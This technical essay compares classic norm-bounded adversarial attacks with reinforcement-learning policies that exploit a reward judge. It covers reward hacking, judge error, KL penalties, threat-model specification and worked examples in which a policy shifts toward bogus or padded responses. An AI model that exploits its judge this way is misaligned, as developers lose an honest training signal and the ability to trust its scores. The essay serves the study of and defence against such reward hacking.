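# Policy optimization and norm-bounded perturbation as models of attacking a reward judge

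## The two kinds of attack on a judge

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. People can grade only a small share of these responses, so another model, the judge, does much of the grading. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$.

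Judges make mistakes, and a process that reinforces high scores will also reinforce outputs that score high by mistake. Reward hacking is when the judge's score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Since about 2013, the older field of adversarial robustness has studied how small deliberate changes to an input make a neural network err, and it has accumulated attack rates, training recipes and theorems. Safety researchers noticed early that a policy in training resembles the attacker in that field. But the two attacks differ mathematically, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

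### How a judge gets its scores

Most judges learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the usual model of those choices, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score, the probability that annotators prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

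$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A gap of 0 between two scores predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Only the gaps affect the fit, so adding five points to every score leaves it unchanged. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a part that outputs a single number.

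For questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems, developers often use a judge that gives a verdict instead. It receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Its errors are easier to count. Accepting a wrong response is a false positive.

In both kinds of attack, the judge stands in for a gold score that is harder to obtain. The gold score is the quality the judge is meant to measure, and in experiments it comes from humans, a rule or a stronger model. The two scores can differ greatly on kinds of text for which nobody collected comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Anthropic's judges, which the paper calls preference models, did well overall on a set of test comparisons but were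 confidently wrong on three. In each, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was polished, thorough-sounding and misleading. The worst case was an answer about American elections that the researchers had written themselves, whereas the judges had learned only from text written by models. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that their judges were not adversarially robust, though the text that fooled them was an ordinary, fluent, wrong answer rather than a small perturbation of another text.

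### The norm-bounded attack

The classic adversarial example starts from an input that the network handles correctly, say a photograph $x$ with the right label $y$. The attacker adds a change $d$ to the pixels and looks for the one that does most damage:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x + d,\, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the loss $L$ is large when the network's output is far from $y$. The norm $\|d\|$ measures the size of the change, and the radius $\epsilon$ caps it. Under the maximum norm, the most common choice in the early papers, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The perturbation set contains all the changed inputs that the rule allows.

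*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard way to solve this problem. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in its direction. If the total change has left the allowed region, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point, a step called projection. The attacker repeats this process many times. It requires the network's weights, or a good substitute for them.

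The fast gradient sign method is an earlier version that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it and explained why such tiny changes work. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the cap on each pixel stays the same.

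A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about $n = 150{,}000$ input values. Suppose every weight has magnitude $m = 0.01$, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.007, the radius with which Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image network's classification in their best-known illustration. The aligned change moves the output by about 10.5. A change of the same size with random signs typically moves it by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03. Using the gradient therefore makes the effect nearly 400 times larger here, but an attacker who can only try inputs and observe the outputs does not have the gradient.

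The attack also assumes that the right answer does not change. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this by the precision of the sensor. If the change is too small for the camera to record, a sensible classifier should give both images the same class, so the attacker never has to ask anyone what $x+d$ shows. When Goodfellow and colleagues train a network on its own adversarial examples, they compare the procedure to asking for labels on new points, with the human labeler replaced by a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". Attacks in this field therefore need no new labeling, but somebody has to supply the gold score for a response that a policy has just generated.

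Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a defence by wrapping a minimization around it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\Big].$$

If the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, is small, the network is guaranteed to resist every attacker who makes only allowed changes. Whether the search finds that maximum has to be tested by experiment. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports restarting the search from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to find much higher losses, though the paper acknowledges that isolated higher peaks could exist. Its best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks tried. These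 figures apply only to a stated set of allowed changes, and a policy does not come with such a set.

### Policy optimization

Training against a judge has a different objective. In the form that Liu and colleagues give (the letter for the coefficient varies from paper to paper), it is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

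The first term is the judge's average score over prompts and the policy's responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which training started, which had usually already learned to imitate good demonstrations. The KL divergence measures this movement as the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If a policy always gives one response that the reference policy gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence on that prompt is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

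Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the judge. But $\beta$ only scales the penalty and doesn't limit how far the policy can drift, and the penalty can be very small. Bai and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001, with a divergence typically under 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of judge score. On the preference scale above, a 0.1-point advantage raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

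A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. In outline, the policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, perhaps eight, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much any one update can change those probabilities, and the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy. Some later variants leave out the penalty or the division by the standard deviation. The policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats.

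Suppose a yes/no judge accepts two responses out of eight, and one of the two is a false positive. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The update therefore reinforces the wrong response exactly as much as the right one. A perfect judge would have accepted only the right response, giving it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The single error changes the wrong response's advantage from negative to positive and reduces the right response's advantage by about a third.

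The step can also miss flaws in the judge, which limits it as an attack. If all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and that prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal. A flaw that none of the sampled responses triggers has no effect on the policy, however severe it is. The algorithm receives only a response and its score, with no gradient through the judge, so it belongs to the class that Mądry and colleagues call zero-order attacks, in which the attacker can evaluate the network on chosen examples but gets no gradient back.

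### Why researchers likened the two

Put the judge's score and the gold score $g$ on the same scale and write $r = g + e$, where $e$ is the judge's error. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[e] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The training signal rewards a point of judge error in the policy's favour as much as a point of quality, so these errors can accumulate without the policy intending to deceive. This is why the policy can be compared to an attacker.

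The analogy between reward hacking and adversarial examples appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and widely read research agenda. The paper describes a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function" and warns that neural networks used to represent abstract goals are, like other neural networks, vulnerable to adversarial examples. It proposes adversarial training as one remedy, but notes that adversarial examples are only one form of reward hacking, so resistance to them can solve only part of the problem. Later uses of the analogy often omit this qualification.

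*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) added a different qualification. Most work on adversarial examples lets the attacker construct any input, whereas a trained agent has to produce the fooling input through its actions in an environment. The paper reproduces a case from Atari games in which this was not much of an obstacle. Researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The score from the reward model climbed while the actual game score collapsed. A language model policy writes the judge's input directly, so the obstacle is instead that it may be unlikely to write a fooling input, and training can reinforce only what it actually writes.

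Researchers in adversarial robustness were making the same connection. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treated robustness as an instance of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. Their paper mostly criticizes the small-perturbation literature, which they thought had settled on rules that matched no real attacker.

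Bai and colleagues then tried to measure this problem. They reasoned that reinforcement learning may exploit any failure of robustness in the judge to get higher reward without better behaviour. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate judge on each half, and used one to supply the reward and the other as a held-out check. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the training judge scored the policy higher than the held-out judge did. Across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger judges were more robust than smaller ones. The design is clever and easy to run, but it probably understates the problem. Both judges learned from the same kind of data and could share a flaw, in which case their scores would rise together and the gap between them would not reveal it. Bai and colleagues say the experiments are not conclusive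 for this reason.

The fullest statement of the analogy came a year later in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. The essay argues that every machine learning system that does something non-trivial has so far failed under a well-resourced attack, and that most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on helper systems that the main system can exploit. It rates the plans by how able the main system is to exploit its helper and by how much incentive it has to do so. Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model gets "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive, because exploiting the judge is part of the training objective. Imitation learning also gets "medium" for ability, but "low" for incentive. FAR.AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the distinction is useful because a flaw in the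 judge becomes dangerous when the main system is rewarded for exploiting it.

The evidence for the first step is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Much of it concerns small perturbations of images. The closest case to policy optimization comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary that beat the superhuman program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. That adversary was a trained policy and was not confined to small edits, but it only had to beat KataGo, whereas a language model has to remain useful after training. The essay gives less evidence about language. It notes that reward models still gave high scores to gibberish, which is why developers needed the KL penalty.

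FAR.AI also discusses the best reply to its own argument, which is that developers can keep collecting human feedback and retraining the judge while the policy trains. The judge then has to be right only about the responses the current policy produces. This is a much weaker requirement than classic robustness, and it reverses the usual order, in which the defender commits to a network before the attacker moves. How much retraining helps depends on how quickly people can correct the judge's flaws. If the policy finds flaws faster than people correct them, the judge is effectively frozen and the Atari result applies.

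Two papers from 2026 treat the attacks as distinct. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes reward hacking as occurring mainly in ordinary language, where responses pick up superficial features that correlate with high scores, and contrasts it with adversarial inputs that are not language at all. *Reward Under Attack* applies perturbations, gradient-based attacks and full reinforcement learning to process reward models, which are judges that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Each method exposed different weaknesses. Under reinforcement learning, policies reached near-perfect judge scores while their accuracy did not change, and part of the gain in score came from style.

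### How the two differ

The decomposition $r = g + e$ also shows a limit of the analogy. In the norm-bounded attack the right answer stays fixed, so any reward the attacker gains comes from error. A policy can also gain reward by actually getting better, and it will move towards quality or error, whichever is easier to find from its samples.

The formulas also place the maximum differently. Robust training takes a separate maximum for each input and then averages, so the attacker can tailor $d$ to each input. Policy optimization takes one maximum over an average. The order matters in practice because a single set of weights has to handle all prompts, and a trick that works on one prompt in ten thousand barely changes the average. It would hardly matter if the policy learned a separate trick for every prompt, which is possible in principle.

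| | Norm-bounded attack | Policy optimization |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One input, by a vector $d$ | The policy's weights, and with them the probabilities of responses to all prompts |
| What limits the change | A hard cap: the norm of $d$ is at most $\epsilon$ | A price: $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy, sometimes close to zero |
| How the attacker searches | By following the network's gradient with respect to the input | By sampling responses and reinforcing those that score above the group's mean |
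| What counts as success | A wrong output on the given input | A higher judge score on average, over prompts and samples |
| Whether the attacker must be useful | No; $d$ has no other purpose | Yes; the policy is the model that developers intend to deploy |

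## Saying what the attacker may do when there is no perturbation set

A robustness figure, such as the 89% of Mądry and colleagues, holds only for the attacker assumed in measuring it. For such a figure to be useful for a reward judge, someone has to specify what the policy may do, and a norm and radius do not describe that.

### What the norm ball supplies

The norm ball, the set of inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given input, limits which inputs the attacker may use. Researchers also assume that such a small change doesn't affect the correct label, so every input in the ball has the same label as the original. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) includes both the limit and the fixed label in its definition of the attack. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "label propagation" for applying a test image's label to its neighbours, which covers only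 a small fraction of the space of possible images.

A policy's response has no labeled neighbour, so a rise in the judge's score is not necessarily error. Suppose the judge's average score rises by 1 point over a training run. Quality may have risen by 1 point with the error unchanged, or it may have fallen by half a point while the error grew by 1.5. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a gold score.

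Gilmer and colleagues discuss a related problem. They assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labeling error, but add that if the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, the whole framework may leave out something important about the system. A policy has such a way, because it can reach its goal by writing a better response.

Even for images, the ball leaves out most of the changes that keep the label fixed. Gilmer and colleagues took the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence of its kind, and changed only the background pixels, without limit. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across each image and needed a median of six tries to cause an error, with no access to the classifier's weights.

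### Small edits and paraphrases

For text, the closest thing to a norm is edit distance, the number of words an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Bounding it limits the attacker well enough, but does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and "Water boils at 40 degrees Celsius" differ by one word, and at sea level only the first is right. The argument from the camera's precision has no counterpart in text, since one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

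Allowing only paraphrases fixes this, because two texts with the same meaning should have nearly the same quality. But somebody has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, so the rule still depends on a gold judgement. It also excludes most of what happens in training, where a policy changes the content of its outputs as well as their wording.

### Requiring a ranking error

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue that judges are easier to test than chatbots. A judge has clearly failed if it scores a rejected response above the chosen one, whereas nobody can list all the undesirable things a chatbot might write. Annotators have already ranked the two responses, so the test needs no new labels. The attacker edits the rejected response for up to 512 rounds, stopping if it scores higher than the chosen one.

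When Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response, they count any rise in score as a success. This is reasonable, since irrelevant text should not improve an answer. But the rule is looser than the one for edited responses, which must close the whole score gap to the competing response. A rise of 0.01 is enough for an inserted sentence, so the two success rates cannot be compared.

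This test again relies on label propagation, which assumes that the rejected response is still worse than the chosen one after the edits. That is plausible for typos and swapped tokens, but a policy can rewrite a poor response until it is better than the chosen one, and then the judge is right to prefer it.

Under the ranking test, ordinary mistakes also count as attacks. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network is wrong about a randomly drawn example. A judge that orders 85% of test pairs correctly scores the rejected response higher in the other 15%, without any edits by an attacker. Reinforcement learning begins this way, with the judge's mistakes about the policy's ordinary samples, so these mistakes matter here even if they sound like a technicality in security research.

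Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, bring the gold score into the definition. For two responses to the same prompt, an attack succeeds if

$$r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad g(x,y_1) < g(x,y_2).$$

The rule works for any response, including a new one, but Bukharin and colleagues found that two similar responses can meet it by chance. If their gold scores are almost equal, a little noise in the judge will put them in the wrong order about half the time. Where a larger reward model could easily supply gold scores, they therefore added a stricter rule. The judge must score the response above the average for the reference policy, and the gold score must be at least 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average. They describe this as the bottom 5%, although for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.

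The choice of rule changes the results a great deal. On test prompts, an attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded 18.8% of the time under the looser rule and never under the strict one. A policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained to find responses on which two judges disagree succeeded every time under both. An ordinary policy that they trained against the judge for three times the number of steps that gave the best results met the looser rule in 7.6% of cases and the strict rule in 1.3%.

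That policy had been trained well past its best point, yet hardly any of its responses count as successful attacks on their own, probably because overtraining had made many responses slightly worse rather than a few terrible. A rule for single responses can miss this, so a threat model for training also needs a rule for the policy as a whole. Under that rule, an attack succeeds if the judge's average score has risen since the start of the run and the average gold score has not.

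Some experiments get an exact gold score by planting flaws in the judge. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the judge accepts the correct answer to each prompt and a fixed list of wrong ones, so the researchers know whether a rewarded response is an exploit. This is a good way to study how exploits spread through a policy, but it cannot reveal flaws that are not on the list.

### Dropping the limit

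Image researchers have also tried dropping the norm bound. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic input on which the classifier disagrees with an oracle, in practice a group of people. Song and colleagues trained an image generator to produce handwritten digits of a requested class, then searched its outputs for images that a classifier got wrong. Their targets included two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that changes within a given radius can cause at most a stated share of errors.

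For the stronger of the two defences, the proof guaranteed that attacks within the radius would succeed at most 5.8% of the time. The generated digits succeeded 88.8% of the time. Song and colleagues point out that this does not break the defence, because its proof never covered images made from scratch. Any policy that writes new responses instead of editing old ones could evade a judge's certificate in the same way.

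The classifier misread every image by design, so the attack failed in the remaining 11.2% of cases because human labelers did not see the digit that the generator was supposed to draw. Five people labeled each image, and the majority decided. They confirmed only 57.3% of the images meant to show a 1. Without this check, Song and colleagues would have reported a success rate of 100% and counted the generator's errors as the classifier's.

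*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out a contest for this kind of attack. Attackers can submit any image, and they win if a panel of people agrees unanimously that it shows a bird (or a bicycle) and the classifier confidently gives the other answer. Three of the rules show what a field has to specify when attacks are not confined to a norm ball. Only unambiguous images count, because an ambiguous image has no correct label. Classifiers can decline to answer, provided that they classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly. Each team can submit only ten attacks a day, because people have to look at every one.

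None of these rules suits a reward judge very well. Many responses are of disputed quality, but the policy gets a score for those too. A judge can decline to score a response, but then the developer must decide what the training algorithm should do with it. The developer could leave it out of the group, for example, so that the update neither reinforces nor discourages it directly. Under the daily quota, a team submitting ten responses a day would need 41 years to submit 150,000, the number of samples after which Bai and colleagues' two judges began to disagree. Developers can therefore apply human gold scores only to a sample of what the policy writes.

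Without a limit, it is also hard to say how strong an attack is. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) acknowledges that such attacks are difficult to compare fairly and that it is unclear how to define a provable defence. Adversarial training gives less protection too. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) built an attack that adapts to the target classifier, and it still succeeded against classifiers trained on its earlier output.

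The definitions are still inadequate. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, criticizes imprecision throughout the literature and offers a formal definition. But that definition requires the attacker to start from a reference image, so it excludes inputs made from scratch, such as a policy's response. *Position* (2025), a polemic about adversarial research on language models, argues that the field's current problems are less clearly defined than the small-perturbation problems it never solved.

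### Moving responses and reweighting them

The remaining substitute for the norm ball is a limit on how far the policy's distribution may drift from the reference policy's. To compare it with the norm ball, write both attackers as choosing a distribution $Q$ near a starting distribution $P$:

$$\max_{Q \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[f(z)].$$

For the image attacker, $P$ is the data distribution and $f$ is the network's loss. For the policy, $P$ is the reference policy's distribution of responses to a prompt and $f$ is the judge's score. The attackers differ in $\mathcal{U}(P)$, the set of distributions each can reach. Some robust methods instead let the reward function vary within a set.

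The image attacker's set uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Think of $P$ as a pile of sand that somebody must rearrange into the shape of $Q$. The infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the longest trip that any grain makes under the plan that keeps the longest trip as short as possible. In 2017, Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that attacking every input within its own norm ball is the same as choosing the worst distribution within a $W_\infty$ ball:

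$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big] \;=\; \max_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta,x,y)].$$

Replacing every input with its worst allowed neighbour moves no point more than $\epsilon$, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball. Conversely, any distribution in the ball comes from moving each point by at most $\epsilon$, and no such move does more damage than the worst one. Each point keeps its label in both cases.

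Other Wasserstein distances limit an average of the distances that points move, rather than the longest one. With the version that averages squared distances, an attacker with 100 images can leave 99 alone and move the last by $10\epsilon$. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves in general that an attacker limited only on average is more powerful than one limited on every point. An image moved by $10\epsilon$ may also no longer show the same thing, so its original label is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

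KL divergence does not measure how far apart responses are. It depends only on the probabilities that the two policies give to each response, so rearranging which text has which pair of probabilities would not change it. A policy in a KL ball can therefore move probability from one response to another, however different the two are. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023) note in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* that a KL set allows an attacker to shift weight between widely separated clusters of points, while a pure transport set does not.

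Suppose the reference policy gives direct answers 90% of the time and evasive ones 10% of the time, and the two kinds of text have little in common. Reversing the proportions gives a policy with a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the reference. A $W_\infty$ ball around the reference with a radius smaller than the gap between the two kinds of text excludes any policy that moves even 1% of the probability from one kind to the other.

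This example uses the question about boiling water again, with "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" as the good response, and compares two bad responses. The probabilities are invented.

| Response | Words changed | Probability under the reference policy | KL cost of always giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water boils at 40 degrees Celsius." | 1 | one in a billion | 20.7 nats |
| "Great question! Many factors matter here, so please consult an expert." | 11 | 5% | 3.0 nats |

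An attacker limited to one single-word edit can produce the false statement but not the evasion. A policy limited to 5 nats can give the evasion every time, but the false statement at most about 27% of the time. Training a judge against single-word edits would therefore not train it to handle the evasion, which the policy is more likely to adopt.

The 27% is above zero, as is typical of language models. To choose each token, a model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, then applies softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has some probability at every position. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. KL divergence is infinite only where the policy uses a response to which the reference policy gives a probability of exactly zero,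 which softmax never does. Exact zeros do arise in practice when numbers round down to zero or when developers sample only from the most likely tokens.

A KL penalty therefore discourages some responses without forbidding any. Consider a string of 100 gibberish tokens, each of which has a one in a thousand chance under the reference policy. A policy that always writes that string has a KL divergence of 691 nats from the reference. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.69 points of judge score, which would be more than offset if the judge overrated the string by one point. The judge is still protected from this string because the policy will never sample it in the first place.

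The coefficient $\beta$ also sets the size of the ball only indirectly. The best policy for a given $\beta$ ends up at some KL divergence, and no other policy within that divergence gets a higher score from the judge. Developers choose $\beta$ and learn this divergence, the ball's radius, only afterwards. The radius is also usually an average over prompts, so an average of 5 nats allows 500 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

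Because of these differences, a guarantee for a norm ball does not carry over to a KL ball. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between Wasserstein sets and classic adversarial training, but no strong theoretical connection between that training and the family of divergences that includes KL. A KL ball of any positive radius contains policies that give some probability to every possible string, including those outside the certified region.

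Birrell and Ebrahimi combine the two sets, so that the attacker first reweights the points and then moves them. They built this for image classifiers, but it also suits the common practice of testing a judge on a saved file of responses. Reweighting is limited to the responses in the file, and moving the points adds close variants that the file lacks.

### Writing the threat model down

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge, starting point and permitted actions, and who moves first. The same five items can be stated for a training run.

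1. Name the starting policy, the prompts and the sampling settings. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) concludes from runs with planted flaws that the risk of a loophole depends on the policy and the judge together, so a description of the judge alone is incomplete.
2. Describe the judge, including everything it reads. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge's output as depending on its instructions, criteria and examples as well as its weights, and a change to any of these creates a different target. Say whether the judge stays frozen. If it does, the policy moves last and can adapt to it.
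3. State what limits the policy: the KL coefficient, the number of steps, the responses per step and any filter that removes responses before scoring. List separately anything that has a probability of exactly zero.
4. Say where the gold score comes from, how many responses will get one, and who decides when graders disagree.
5. Fix the rule for success in advance, both for a single response and for the policy's averages.

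For a mathematics run, the entries might read as follows. The policy starts from a named checkpoint and generates eight responses to each problem, for 500 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. A frozen judge receives the problem, the reference answer and the response, and outputs yes or no. Every 50 steps, a symbolic checker regrades 2,000 fresh responses, and two people settle the cases it cannot parse. A response is an exploit if the judge accepts it and the checker does not. The run has gone wrong if the judge's acceptance rate has risen by five points since the start and the checker's has not risen. Each check needs about 2,000 responses because with 200 responses and an acceptance rate near 50%, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of five points.

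## Calculating what a KL limit allows a policy to do

The KL coefficient listed in a training run's threat model gives little idea, on its own, of what the policy can do. A few lines of algebra are enough to calculate this for an idealized optimizer, which finds the best policy for the training objective instead of approaching it by sampling. Real training usually stops short of that optimum, so the results describe what a KL limit allows rather than what a given run will do.

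### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. Multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Researchers call this the tilted policy. To see that it is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

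$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the tilted policy is the unique best one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result without calculus and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Physicists know the tilted policy as the Boltzmann distribution, with $\beta$ as the temperature.

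The formula is easiest to use as a ratio of two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Each $\beta$ points by which one response's judge score exceeds another's multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, or about 2.7. A rare response can therefore become more likely than a common one if its score is high enough, and a smaller $\beta$ reduces the advantage it needs.

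Dymetman also proves that the tilted policy has the smallest KL divergence of any policy with the same average judge score, so real training gets a lower score at the same divergence.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy can give a plain answer to a question, a heavily padded answer, or a bogus response that fools the judge completely. The judge scores the padded answer slightly higher than the plain one. The top two rows of the table give each response's two scores, and the rows below give its probability under the reference policy and under the tilted policy for three values of $\beta$.

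| | Plain | Padded | Bogus | Mean judge score | Mean gold score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | | | |
| Gold score | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | | | |
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.460 | 0.535 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.010 | 0.661 | 0.328 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 6.8 |

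At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy has barely changed, but the mean gold score has fallen from 0.82 to 0.67. Almost all of this loss comes from padding, an ordinary judging error on a common response. The policy still gives the bogus response only 0.5% of the time. That response becomes a serious problem at $\beta = 0.02$, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the policy gives almost nothing else.

Correcting one of the judge's mistakes can lead the policy to exploit the other more. Suppose developers fix the padding problem by retraining the judge to give padded answers 0.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the mean gold score rises from 0.67 to 0.91. At $\beta = 0.02$, it falls from 0.27 to 0.03, because much of the probability that had gone to padded answers now goes to the bogus response. Which error matters most therefore depends on how hard the policy optimizes.

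### The price of a flaw

The same approach gives the cost of making any kind of response common. Take a set of responses with total probability $p$ under the reference policy, and suppose that a trained policy produces them with probability $q$. The cheapest way to get there is to multiply every probability inside the set by one factor and every probability outside it by another. The KL divergence is then

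$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

When $q = 1$, this reduces to $-\ln p$. Always producing something from a set that the reference policy hits once in a million samples therefore costs 13.8 nats. Partial use is cheaper:

| Probability under the reference policy | Cost of always using it | Highest share at 2 nats | Highest share at 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 nats | 82% | 100% |
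| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 39% | 91% |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 18% | 48% |

Now let the set contain every bad response that the judge accepts. Its probability $p$ is then the reference error rate, the chance that the reference policy produces a bad response and the judge accepts it. Together with the KL divergence, $p$ limits how often a trained policy can fool the judge. This limit does not depend on how well the judge resists small edits. A judge with a reference error rate of 5% is a much worse reward than one with a rate of one in a billion, even if the first withstands every one-word edit and a gradient attack breaks the second on every prompt.

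Reducing the reference error rate lowers the worst share only slowly, because the KL divergence needed to reach a given share grows with the logarithm of $1/p$. At 2 nats, cutting the reference error rate a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, lowers the worst share from 39% to 18%. Holding the worst share to 1% at 2 nats would take a reference error rate of about $10^{-89}$.

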